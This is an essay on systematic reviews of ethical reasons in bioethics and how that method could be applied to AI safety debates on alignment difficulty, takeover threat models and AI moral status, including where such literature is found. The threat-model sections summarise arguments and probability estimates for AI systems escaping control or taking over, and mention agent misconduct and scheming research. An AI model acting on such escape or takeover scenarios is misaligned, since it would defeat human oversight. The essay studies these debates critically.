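# Systematic reviews of reasons and the debates about AI safety

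## What a systematic review is, and why bioethics applied it to arguments

A systematic review is a literature review whose authors state in advance their question, how they will search, which publications they will include and how they will combine the findings, so that other people can check the work and repeat it. The method is best known from medicine, where doctors rely on such reviews to choose treatments and write clinical guidelines. *Fallacious, misleading and unhelpful* (Birchley and Ives, 2022) dates the first example to 1904, a review of typhoid vaccines. *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons* (Sofaer and Strech, 2011) traces the method to social scientists of the late 1970s, who studied questions such as how class size relates to pupils' achievement. Since the late 1990s bioethicists, who study the moral questions that medicine and research raise, have applied the method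 to a literature made up largely of arguments. Debates about AI safety also consist largely of arguments, so anyone who wants an orderly account of them can learn from the bioethicists' successes and failures.

In a clinical review, researchers set a question, search for studies that address it, appraise those studies and combine the results. The question follows a set form that names a population, an intervention or exposure, a comparison and an outcome. Sofaer and Strech use the example of whether, in people aged 18 or over, smoking more than 12 cigarettes a day increases the lifetime incidence of lung cancer compared with not smoking. The reviewers then search for every publication that addresses the question. They include only studies that meet conditions they wrote down beforehand, and they describe the search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. In the appraisal, they identify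 each study's answer and judge how credible it is. In the smoking example, one study may give strong reason to think that smoking raises cancer incidence slightly, while another gives weak reason to think that it raises it a great deal.

Reviewers then combine these answers into one, or conclude that the question is still open. When the studies measure the same quantity, reviewers can combine the results arithmetically, which statisticians call meta-analysis. The simplest version weights each study's estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error (the usual measure of how far chance may have thrown the estimate off). Suppose, with invented numbers, that one study puts the extra lifetime risk at 10 percentage points with a standard error of 1, and another puts it at 20 points with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and ¼, and the combined estimate is (1 × 10 + ¼ × 20) ÷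 1¼ = 12 points, much closer to the more precise study's estimate. Much of the difficulty in applying systematic reviews to ethics arises because arguments, such as those for or against euthanasia, have no standard error.

Systematic reviews are designed to prevent cherry-picking. The literature on most clinical questions is too large for a doctor or an official to find, judge and piece together, so they read only part of it, which may not represent the whole. A reviewer who is free to choose studies may also, knowingly or not, choose those that favour their own view. Fixing the selection rules beforehand makes this harder, because reviewers cannot then quietly drop an awkward study that meets them. The rules do not protect against a literature that is already lopsided. Sofaer and Strech argue that in ethics, a faithful summary of what a field's authors concluded is of little use if those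 authors overlooked a strong reason or put it badly.

Clinical guidelines and health policies contain moral judgements as well as medical ones, such as whether people who took part in a drug trial should go on receiving the drug when the trial ends, or when a doctor may override the wishes of a sick child's parents. Mertz, Kahrass and Strech (2016), in *Current state of ethics literature synthesis*, observed that bodies such as the Cochrane Collaboration, whose handbook is the main guide to clinical reviews, gave detailed instructions for collecting empirical research but did not explain whether or how these applied to ethical argument. For ethics, guideline writers depended on what Mertz and colleagues call "eminence-based" input, the opinion of respected people. Competent ethicists can argue equally well for opposite conclusions, so the choice of expert may determine the advice.

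Laurence McCullough and colleagues had made an early proposal for such reviews in 2007. They worried that doctors who lacked the skill to find and assess the ethics literature would make biased decisions, and they tried out a review on seven articles about hiding medication in patients' food or drink. They wanted reviewers to work out whether a practice is justified. Sofaer and Strech shared the worry but wanted reviewers to report the reasons authors have given for and against the practice. They had already finished their own review, on access to trial drugs after a trial, which they believed was the first of its kind to cover a large and mature literature. Birchley and Ives, who would like bioethicists to give up the label "systematic review", think it appeals partly because it may bring credibility, policy influence and funding.

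### How common the practice has become

In April 2015 Mertz and colleagues searched PubMed, PhilPapers and Google Scholar for reviews of normative literature, meaning writing that argues about what people ought to do. They found 84, including some that mixed normative with empirical work, published in 65 journals between 1997 and 2015. Four in five appeared in the last ten years of that period. The criteria were loose, however, since a review on a medical topic qualified if it described at least some elements of a repeatable literature search. Reviewers called their own work "systematic" in only 31 of the 84, and only 38 reviews reported anything about each of search, selection, analysis and synthesis. Twenty cited an established review method, and nine of those cited the one by McCullough and colleagues. In ten, the reviewers said they had followed a reporting standard, in most cases PRISMA,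 the checklist used for clinical reviews.

In a follow-up, *What methods do reviews of normative ethics literature use*, Mertz, Strech and Kahrass (2017) examined the same 84 reviews in more detail. The reviewers had given good accounts of where they looked, but much less detail about what they did with the texts they found.

| What the reviewers reported | Reviews (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Which databases they searched | 78 |
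| A search string that someone else could run again | 33 |
| What kind of information they took from the texts | 55 |
| How they extracted it | 31 |
| Which ethical approach guided the analysis | 12 |
| Anything about quality appraisal | 20 |
| How they carried out the appraisal | 13 |

The figure of 12 for ethical approach is a concern because a reader who thinks in terms of duties will mark some passages as raising an ethical issue that a reader who thinks only in terms of consequences will pass over. Without knowing the approach, nobody can tell why a passage was included in the review. Twenty reviews mentioned quality appraisal, the step at which a review judges how far each source deserves belief. Seven of them said they had not attempted it, and five of those seven said this was because no suitable criteria exist for normative literature.

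These figures describe what reviewers reported, which may be less than what they did, although Mertz and colleagues also counted a method when two of them independently judged that a review had used it without saying so. The difficulty of handling arguments can't fully explain the gaps in method, because Mertz, Nobile and Kahrass (2020), in *Systematic reviews of empirical literature on bioethical topics*, found much the same gaps in 76 reviews of surveys, interviews and similar studies from 1997 to 2017. Part of the problem seems to be that the practice was young and reviewers had not yet agreed on what to report.

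Birchley and Ives made what appears to be the latest count in October 2020. They searched PubMed for systematic reviews from the previous five years with "bioethics" in the title or abstract, screened 122 results and kept 34 reviews or protocols that analysed an ethical question. Sixteen of these cited no method. Six cited the instructions for a review of reasons that Strech and Sofaer had published in 2012, which only one of the earlier 84 had done, so researchers had begun to use the purpose-built methods. The 34 in five years do not show a decline from the nine to 12 a year that Mertz and colleagues had found for the years up to 2015, because Birchley and Ives's exercise was, by their own description, small and informal, and a search for one keyword in one database will miss many reviews.

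Reviewers have continued to publish. In *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans (2025) asked whether health professionals may refuse, for reasons of conscience, to take part in assisted dying where it is legal. They registered their plan beforehand and searched 13 databases of medicine, philosophy and theology. Each separately screened 4,614 titles and then 947 abstracts, and they agreed on 92% of the titles and 89% of the abstracts. The first author read the full texts, and both checked the works that articles cited and the works that cited them, which left 58 articles. For each article they highlighted the relevant passages, wrote a summary and drew up a scheme linking its concepts and arguments to their research questions. They then merged the 58 schemes into one. They classed 32 articles as favouring a compromise, in which professionals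 may refuse under certain conditions. Another 18 defended "conscience absolutism", roughly the view that professionals may refuse any involvement, and eight held that such refusals are incompatible with the duties of the profession.

Three of the four clinical steps are easy to recognise in this, but appraisal is not. Because there was no accepted standard, Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans relied on peer review and the reputation of academic publishers, which in effect left the judgement to the journals' referees. Another recent review of ethical arguments, *The use of social media in social care*, also has four steps, but the "assessment" in its third step appears to concern an article's relevance, with no separate step for judging the quality of its argument. Relying on referees also led Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans to exclude preprints, blogs, magazines and book chapters. A reviewer who applied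 that rule to AI safety would exclude most of the texts in which people currently argue about it.

### Three debates about AI

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His evidence comes largely from automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misconduct by AI agents to practically nothing. Leike grants that nobody knows how to align systems whose work people can no longer follow, but he thinks it is enough to build an AI researcher about as good as human ones, whose work people can still read, and have it work on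 that harder problem. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is less optimistic. According to Patel's summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better grading of models' behaviour to help for the next few generations, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano also describes the plan as hoping that AI systems will find the solution, so he and Leike disagree less about the plan than about how likely it is to work. The titles of papers in this debate don't reliably indicate their positions. Leike's hopeful paper is called *Alignment is not solved*, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, begins by granting that most current language models are pretty well aligned.

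A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a specified harm. The starkest one in wide circulation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarized in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, argues that AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than humans at everything and that success would end life on Earth. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that they looked for evidence in the book and found none. They have a stake in the matter, since they are answering critics who tell them that their own work will destroy the world. But Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, makes a similar complaint and adds that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. Many people hold views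 in between. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's odds of more than 98%. Christiano, in a lecture that Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, sees a high risk of takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems with their own goals would run things and an ordinary person could no more stop them than stop the US military. Christiano puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The one-in-three figure in Patel's summary is instead the chance that, with no slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

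The debate about moral status is about whether the interests of AI systems could matter morally for their own sake, as most people think a dog's do. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in the book *The Moral Circle* (2025), argues that people owe some consideration to any being with a realistic chance of mattering, and that AI systems may soon be among them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in an essay of August 2025 that there is no evidence of consciousness in present systems, that work on their welfare is premature and dangerous, and that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. The two positions only partly conflict, because Sebo's argument is about how to act when one is unsure, and it could hold even if Suleyman is right about every system that exists today.

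Several kinds of people could use a fair synthesis of these debates. A research manager must divide staff between improving present methods and looking for new ones, and the right division depends on how hard alignment is. An official who drafts safety rules needs to know which routes to catastrophe the rules should block, and which of those routes critics have given good reason to doubt. A company that deletes old models, or trains new ones to deny having feelings, is acting on a view about moral status, even if nobody there has examined it. Experience in bioethics suggests some caution about whether such readers would use a synthesis in this way. Nobile, Randjbar Moshtaghin and colleagues (2023), in *What can the citations of systematic reviews of ethical literature tell us*, found that people who cite ethics reviews rarely do so to draw up guidelines.

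None of these readers can get through the material unaided. Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans had to go through thousands of titles for a question far narrower than any of the three, even though databases index the literature they searched. Barnett and colleagues complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", and the replies are as scattered as the case itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* exists because its author knew of objections by Christiano, Joe Carlsmith and others but knew of no place that collected them as an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. In about a week of November 2026, Christiano alone produced three evenings of lectures and a 99-minute interview. So people read only part of the material, and their conclusions depend heavily on which part. An official who happened on Leike's post would come away fairly reassured about alignment,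 unlike one who happened on Patel's interview.

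## Asking for the right answer or asking which reasons have been given

Reviewers could help such an official in two ways. In a review of conclusions, they answer an ethical question by weighing the conclusions of the publications they find. In a review of reasons, they ask which reasons authors have given for and against a view and how authors have used them, but leave the conclusion to the official.

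The review of conclusions came first. McCullough, Coverdale and Chervenak (2007) began *Constructing a Systematic Review for Argument-Based Clinical Ethics Literature* with a case from a hospital where one of them worked. A patient with a major mental disorder was disrupting the ward and refusing his medication. A member of the clinical team suggested hiding the drug in his food. This seemed less of a violation than holding him down and injecting it, which Texas law allowed with a court order.

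They turned the case into a question with the same four parts as a clinical question. The population was patients with mental disorders such as schizophrenia or dementia, the intervention was medication hidden in food or drink, and the comparison was prescribing it openly or giving it by force. Only the outcome was of a new kind, since they asked whether the practice was ethically justifiable rather than whether it led to a physical result such as death or recovery.

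They searched PubMed, looked through anthologies on psychiatric ethics by hand and followed up reference lists. They left out surveys, as well as letters, which they thought too short for a proper argument. This left four articles and three opinion pieces or editorials. They gave each a score out of five, based on criteria such as stating a focused question and arguing well, and recorded its position. By their account, two of the seven defend hidden medication in at least some circumstances, two reject it, one advises psychiatrists against routinely telling families to hide medication, one mostly raises questions, and one takes no definite position.

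McCullough and colleagues concluded that the literature leaned against hiding medication and so placed a "modest burden of proof" on anyone in favour. They thought the burden would have been heavier if the opponents had argued to a proper standard. To meet it, they argued that respect for autonomy does not rule out deception when illness has taken away a patient's capacity to decide, and that a patient that ill cannot appreciate a relationship of trust either. They added that leaving the patient untreated fails the duty to do good, and that force risks physical injury and psychological harm. They concluded that hiding medication is justified for patients who have largely lost the capacity to decide, physically resist treatment and get worse as a result, provided that the hospital has a policy to prevent abuse.

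Their final answer thus goes against the leaning of the literature. They reached it through their own argument, using the seven publications as a source of issues to consider. It is also unclear how they got from seven positions to a leaning, since they describe no method for combining the conclusions, as Birchley and Ives point out. The scores can't have had much influence, because the three publications with the highest score, 3.5, are the one that advises against routine use and the two that take the least definite positions.

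### Why Sofaer and Strech changed the question

Sofaer and Strech think that better scoring would not save this design, because the mistake is to ask an ethical question at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reviewers who ask an ethical question build their answer out of the answers that publications give to it.
2. Those answers are only as good as the reasons behind them, and a whole literature can omit a strong reason or present it badly.
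3. Even a complete and excellent literature may support several conflicting conclusions, each of them reasonable, because people weigh the same reasons differently and apply them in different settings.
4. Decision-makers may fail to appreciate this and take the reported conclusion as the correct one.

They conclude that a review of conclusions may mislead the people who rely on it.

The literature on hidden medication supports the point about badly presented reasons. Its most frequent objection was that the practice violates autonomy, and McCullough and colleagues complain that authors asserted this without arguing for it. The point about conflicting conclusions is harder to answer, because it would hold however good the literature became. The same considerations about force, deception and trust could reasonably lead a hospital with close outside supervision to permit hidden medication and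 a hospital without it to forbid the practice, so a single verdict would be wrong for one of them.

Sofaer and Strech's claim that decision-makers would be misled is a factual one, and they offer it as a hypothesis. McCullough and colleagues could reply that they warned readers about the weakness of the seven publications. Sofaer and Strech fear that policymakers will ignore such warnings, or will accept the conclusion for lack of another. The 2007 paper gives some ground for this fear. Its abstract mentions that the publications provided rationales for hiding medication, with safeguards against abuse, but not that on the whole they leaned against the practice. A doctor who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the literature favoured it.

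Sofaer and Strech's remedy is to ask a factual question about the literature. In their example, reviewers ask which reasons authors have given for the view that ensuring former trial participants can get the trial drug after the trial is, or is not, obligatory, and how authors have used those reasons. They don't ask whether it is obligatory. Reviewers then record every reason mention, which is a passage in a publication that gives a reason. For each one they note its narrow type, its broad type, the side on which the author uses it, and whether the author accepts it. For instance, avoiding exploitation is a broad type, with separate narrow types for exploiting participants and exploiting the countries that host the research. Reviewers need to note whether the author accepts the reason because authors may mention a reason often but reject it.

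Asking which reasons have been given also removes the need to grade arguments. Reviewers of clinical studies have to judge how far to believe each finding, because it may be wrong. In a review of reasons, they only have to show that someone has published a certain reason, and the publication itself proves that.

Sofaer and Strech concede that a review of reasons does not help anyone pick out the strong reasons or weigh them, so they want decision-makers to receive it together with a separate analysis of the best ones. They also concede that it may represent industry, regulators and trial participants poorly, depending on the literature it covers. Any reason missing from the whole literature will also be missing from the review, although a long list may help readers think of what has been left out.

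They also accept that readers may mistake the most common reasons for the strongest. They propose adding a warning and studying whether it works. If it doesn't, they would give bioethicists the full list and policymakers only the strong reasons, without the counts if necessary. To serve policymakers, the readers who most need the review, someone would then have to decide which reasons are strong. The reviewers had avoided that task by asking which reasons have been given instead of which answer is right.

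Birchley and Ives doubt that a warning would be enough. A list of short summaries does not show the flaws in each argument, so policymakers will rely on something easy to see, such as how often a reason appears. They would prefer reviewers to judge the arguments openly, and policymakers to consult several such judgements by different people. This would avoid the danger of relying on a single verdict, but it would add to the reading that policymakers wanted a review to reduce.

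Bioethicists seem to have moved towards the review of reasons. Up to 2015, more reviewers had cited McCullough and colleagues' method, but in Birchley and Ives's later sample only two did, while six cited Strech and Sofaer's *How to write a systematic review of reasons* (2012). *Conscientious objection to participation in abortion by midwives and nurses* (2018), which took the review-of-reasons approach, explains that a factual question better suited its interest in the reasons people had put forward.

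### What the first review of reasons found

Sofaer and Strech's own review of access to trial drugs, *Reasons Why Post-Trial Access to Trial Drugs Should, or Need not be* (2011), covers publications from January 1991 to September 2009. Its abstract reports that the search found 2,060 publications, but *Did we describe what you meant?* (Mertz, Sofaer and Strech, 2014), a later check of the coding, gives 2,039. Both report that the review included 75. In these, the reviewers identified 781 mentions of reasons, which they sorted into 36 broad and 235 narrow types. Some of the reasons were moral, and others concerned the law, people's interests and incentives, or practical difficulties.

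No publication mentioned more than 59 of the narrow types, a quarter of the total. The one that mentioned 59 was an informal review that Sofaer and Strech considered excellent. The average informal review mentioned 24, about a tenth. Even major reports by official bodies, including the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, omitted whole families of reasons.

The comparison somewhat overstates the review's advantage. A list that pools reasons from 75 publications will nearly always be longer than the list from any one of them, and someone writing an informal review may leave out reasons that seem weak. The size of the gap also depends on how finely reviewers divide the reasons, and Sofaer and Strech accept that some entries on their list may belong together. The gap is smaller for broad types of reason, since the fullest publication mentioned 22 of the 36, or 61%. Someone who read only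 that publication would have met most of the main lines of argument but missed most of the variations on them. They would also have missed 14 broad types, which is still a large gap.

The pattern of reasons may be more useful to a committee than their number. Avoiding exploitation was the reason mentioned most often, at 96 times, and authors disagreed about what it implied. Early authors commonly held that avoiding exploitation required access after the trial, and prominent guidelines from that period were written on that assumption. Later authors tended to reject this view, so an official who followed those guidelines would have been relying on a view that was losing support among specialists.

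The reasons that authors endorsed most often included some used only to support access and some used only to oppose it. Sofaer and Strech took this as a sign that bioethicists might never agree, and that committees might need a fair procedure for deciding instead. Arguments from participants' rights were rare and poorly developed, so a reader who sampled the literature could easily have missed them. Authors also contradicted one another on matters of fact, such as what access would cost and whether it was legal. Sofaer wrote the review partly to prepare for drafting guidelines with the UK's National Research Ethics Service, so at least one policy writer had a use for it, though that writer was also one of the reviewers.

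### Turning the AI debates into questions about reasons

Whether trial participants should get the drug is a normative question, meaning one about what people should do. Much of the argument about AI safety is over predictive questions, which are about what will happen. The debate about moral status also raises a conceptual question about what could count as a mind. (Strech and Sofaer use "conceptual" more broadly, to include the normative question of whether abortion is permissible.) Reviewers could ask the following reason-focused questions about the three debates.

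| Debate | Which reasons have authors given for the view that ... | Main kind |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | extensions of present methods will, or will not, make AI systems more capable than people reliably do what their developers intend? | Predictive |
| Threat models | AI systems with goals of their own will, or will not, take control from people if companies go on building more capable ones? | Predictive |
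| Moral status | an AI system could, or could not, have interests that count morally for their own sake? | Conceptual |

In each case reviewers would also ask how authors have used the reasons, as Sofaer and Strech did.

What the reviewers find depends on how the question is worded. Leike's optimism is largely about an AI researcher roughly as good as human ones, while Christiano's doubts are about controlling superintelligence. If the question about alignment did not specify how capable the systems are, the two would seem to give opposite answers. The question about takeover has a condition but no date, which suits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about what follows if anyone builds superhuman AI. Christiano's estimates for the next year and the next three years need a question with a deadline. Other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons, need separate questions.

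The question about moral status leaves out much of the disagreement between Sebo and Suleyman, because Sebo's duty of consideration and Suleyman's advice to companies are both normative claims. To capture them, reviewers would also need to ask which reasons have been given for the view that companies should, or need not, consider the possible interests of AI systems.

A neutral list of reasons is best suited to normative questions. Members of a hospital committee may read that trial participants deserve something in return for taking risks to benefit others, and that providing the drug would take money from other research. Two members can weigh these reasons differently without either being mistaken. The reviewers leave the weighing to the committee members, who should be the ones to make that choice.

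Readers don't have this freedom with predictions. AI systems will either take control or not, and how much a reason should count towards a forecast depends on how the world works, not on the reader's values. People with the same evidence may reasonably give different probabilities, but later evidence can show that one of their reasons was false. Someone who wants a forecast needs to know when that has happened. Reviewers who ask only which reasons have been published don't need to mention it, because a refuted reason still counts as published.

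Sofaer and Strech give an example of such a refutation. Many ethicists argue that research participants should receive no more than their costs, because larger payments may lead them to underestimate the risks. Limited evidence now indicates that higher payments are not associated with a reduced ability to assess risk. Sofaer and Strech grant that there may be other grounds for opposing large payments, but they question the legitimacy of a guideline based on a falsehood. They think the example supports their method, because a review of reasons identifies factual assumptions that researchers can then test. That is a fair point, but someone still has to do the testing, and a list compiled only from the ethicists' articles would still include the reason without the new evidence against it.

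Normative questions can depend on factual claims. Baby, De Maeseneer and Dierickx (2026), in *Gender-Affirming Surgery as a Treatment Option for Gender Dysphoria in Adults*, asked which ethical reasons authors had given for the view that such surgery is, or is not, ethically justified. They found 231 reason mentions in 29 articles and sorted them into 84 narrow and 15 broad types. Following Strech and Sofaer's method, they included reasons whatever their quality or scientific basis and left out purely empirical studies. Some of the reasons appeal to differences in the brain as a cause of gender dysphoria, while others hold that no biological cause has been well established. Readers cannot settle that disagreement by consulting their values, and the review does not include the studies that bear on it. An official who asks whether to restrict the training of larger AI models also faces both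 a factual question about the size of the risk and a question, partly of values, about how much present benefit to give up for a given reduction in that risk.

In the debate about alignment, a reason can go out of date within months. Suppose ten papers had argued that alignment is hard because AI agents kept committing the kind of misconduct that, by Leike's account, simple additions to training data have since almost eliminated. Reviewers would list the reason with ten mentions and Leike's result as a single mention on the other side, although the result bears directly on whether the ten papers were right. Other reasons cannot yet be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is about machines that nobody has built, and Barnett and colleagues complain that such stories are unfalsifiable. A neutral list would not distinguish these reasons from ones that an experiment could refute next month. Reviewers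 could mark the difference by recording, for each predictive reason, what observation would count against it and whether anyone has since made that observation. But they would then be appraising the reasons, at least partly, which Sofaer and Strech's choice of question was supposed to make unnecessary.

The case for reviewing conclusions is stronger when the conclusions are forecasts. Forecasters can state probabilities, which reviewers can combine and eventually score against the outcome. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Christiano's figure of about 10% for a takeover within a year would score 0.01 if no takeover happened and 0.81 if one did. A forecast of 1% would score 0.0001 if no takeover happened, so a single year without one would hardly separate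 the two forecasts. Sofaer and Strech's worry about incomplete literatures also applies to forecasts. If forecasters have all overlooked the same route to catastrophe, they will all be too confident, and combining their probabilities will not correct the error.

Evidence does less to settle what could count as a mind. Suleyman's claim that there is no evidence of consciousness in present AI systems depends on a view of what such evidence would look like, and people who disagree about that may draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. A list of conceptual reasons should therefore go out of date more slowly than a list of predictive ones. It can also show where authors use the same word differently. Sofaer and Strech found that authors meant starkly different things by "exploitation" and "reciprocity", and that many showed no awareness of some of the other meanings. Reviewers may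 well find the same with "consciousness". Even so, whether an old model could have interests does not depend on the values of the company about to delete it, and the people deciding whether to delete it would need to know which of the listed arguments are good.

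## Finding the literature when much of it is outside journals

Reviewers can report only the conclusions or reasons they find, and most begin by searching databases that index academic journals. *Who should be included in first-in-human trials?* is a review of reasons about the first tests of new drugs in people. The reviewers consulted a librarian and chose six medical, philosophical and multidisciplinary databases. They split their question into three concepts (first-in-human trials, participants and reasons), read relevant publications to collect synonyms for each, and joined the synonyms into a search string. In such a string, OR between two words retrieves texts that contain either word, and AND retrieves only texts that contain both. The reviewers ran the search in June 2023, updated it twice, and searched for books separately in a university library's catalogue.

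Reviewers then remove duplicates and screen the remaining records, usually by title and abstract first and then by full text. Many also follow citations to and from the included texts, which is called snowballing. For *Should biomedical research with great apes be restricted?*, a librarian searched seven databases, and the reviewers also searched reference lists and the contents pages of two animal ethics journals. Sofaer and Strech call the usual term for this kind of search, "exhaustive", misleading because a search designed to find everything may fail to.

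Database searches are likely to miss relevant literature in ethics. Sofaer and Strech point out that arguments are scattered across several fields, that more of them appear in books, and that databases index them poorly, so even reference librarians have trouble finding them. Mertz and colleagues counted 108 different databases and search engines in their sample of ethics reviews, but 14 reviews relied on PubMed alone, and only about 60% of reviewers reported any additional method such as snowballing. Reviews that skip such methods may miss many sources. *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence* reports how the 495 sources in one large review were found. Planned searches accounted for 30%, snowballing for 51%, and personal knowledge or contacts for 24%, with some overlap. The proportions will vary from review to review, but this team would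 have missed most of its sources if it had used only the searches it planned.

### Searching only the journals

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) was an early use of the clinical method on a question about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. On 26 August 2020 the team searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic work, and the database of the ACM, a computing society. The search combined terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI" and "technological singularity" with terms such as "safety", "risk" and "threat".

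| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Found in the three databases | 136 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 97 |
| Left after screening titles and abstracts | 17 |
| Left after reading full texts | 11 |
| Added from 18 candidates in reference lists | 5 |
| Included | 16 |

They accepted only English articles in peer-reviewed journals. They excluded books, conference papers, preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review), other grey literature, reviews, editorials, and commentaries on the different viewpoints about human-level AI.

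Those rules excluded most of the works that had shaped the subject. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which McLean and colleagues cite repeatedly in their introduction, is a book, as are Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues set out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, is a preprint. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk appeared in a journal, but it is a review. McLean and colleagues observe that fewer than a third of its 314 references are to peer-reviewed journal articles. The rules also excluded sceptical work, such as a 2012 book chapter in which Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued that belief in a coming "singularity" rests on faith.

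The search terms were also a problem, so looser rules alone would not have been enough. McLean and colleagues searched for "technological explosion", although the usual phrase, which they use themselves, is "intelligence explosion". The abstract of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents in machine learning systems and contains none of their terms for AGI. Their published search string has no brackets to show which terms belong together, so another team could not be sure of repeating the search. The rules were also hard to apply consistently. One of the 16 included papers, by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, appears in the review's reference list as a chapter in an edited book. It had also come out in an online journal, so its eligibility depended on which version the reviewers had in mind.

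McLean and colleagues wanted to know, among other things, how much formal scientific study the subject had received, and a journals-only rule is reasonable for that purpose. They found very little, which was worth publishing, and they worried that the lack of study would lead policymakers to underestimate the risks. But their stated research question was what the risks are, and 16 articles are a limited basis for answering it. They sorted the risks into six categories, such as AGI escaping its owners' control and AGI with unsafe goals. These categories are so broad that most of the excluded books would probably fit into them, so the review mainly lost particular arguments. McLean and colleagues acknowledged that relevant work might be in the formats they had excluded, and that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences.

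Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched more widely. They combined terms for AI and machine learning with any word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for stages in a system's life, such as design and deployment. They found 2,666 records up to 1 November 2023 in Scopus and Web of Science. Tens of thousands of machine learning papers contain a word such as "robust", so the search probably had a further, unreported limit. Snowballing from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, added another 117 and brought in some preprints. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

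The largest group of these papers deals with noise and outliers, for example how to keep an image classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, including the papers on existential risk and on whether an AI system would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is far broader than existential risk and continues ordinary safety engineering. Their review does show a large body of peer-reviewed work on everyday failures. The proportions are less informative, because "robust" is a standard word in work on noise and because the search did not cover LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, two websites they call central to some parts of the field. They list this as a limitation and recommend that later reviewers include such material.

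### Where people now argue about AI safety

Conferences have become a much larger source since McLean and colleagues' search. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from the three main machine learning conferences by title and abstract. The model labelled 2,328 as AI safety papers, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These included 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, but only 34 on scheming and deception, eight on strategy and forecasting, and two on AI welfare. The conferences therefore have almost nothing for a review of the moral status debate, and although they have many experiments relevant to alignment difficulty, probably few of the papers discuss what the results imply about the problem as a whole.

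Work on fairness, accountability and auditing has its own conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, but only 2.5% of them came from the three that specialise in ethics and society. Reviewers who want the reasons these researchers give have to search such conferences specifically.

Much of the argument about AI safety never reaches a conference. Many safety researchers find conference publishing too slow, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months. Researchers outside universities told David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write conference papers, or were too busy. They post preprints instead, or write for LessWrong and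 the more selective Alignment Forum. MacKinlay and Riedel, who announced plans for a peer-reviewed alignment journal in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), think existing venues serve conceptual and theoretical work especially badly. Such work often needs closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference.

Forum posts are missing from the academic indexes and usually have no abstract. Their authors can also rewrite them without notice, so two reviewers who read the same post a month apart may record different reasons. Some of the best objections are in the comments, which reviewers will lose if they save only the post. Under the journal announcement, for example, one reader argues that the journal's label is too narrow because much foundational safety research isn't about alignment.

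Preprints and conference papers are easier to find but often exist in several versions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lacks the full text of 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 because their titles had changed between submission and final publication. Companies publish arguments in research posts and in the long documents that accompany new models, where a paragraph on how well present methods will hold up may appear deep in a report on test results. Library catalogues describe a book by its title and a few subject headings, which seldom reveal the reasons it gives.

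A keyword search cannot find what was said in a podcast or lecture unless someone has transcribed it. Summaries are a poor substitute because they can leave unclear what an estimate refers to. These sources also overlap, as Christiano's lectures and interview and the news reports about them do, so reviewers need to group versions of the same case before treating any of them as a separate source.

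Vocabulary matters most, because it can bias a review towards one side. "Alignment" is the usual word on the forums, but some academics prefer "steerability", and a search for "alignment" also brings in papers about matching up sequences of data. Critics may avoid the field's terms altogether. Barnett and colleagues' *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, for example, doesn't have "alignment", "safety" or "risk" in its title. Reviewers who take all their search terms from one camp will mostly find that camp's reasons. A review on the moral consideration of artificial entities missed a well-known opposing article because of its keywords.

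Reviewers can still search this material. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, an annual survey by a small team, covered the year to 30 November 2025. According to its *Methodology* page, the team searched preprints for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and also covered all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts on AI, several people's lists of links, and a year of Twitter. They found about 3,300 candidate links and included about 800 in the review. The team used software to collect and filter links, found that the software systematically missed things, and went through the filtered list by hand.

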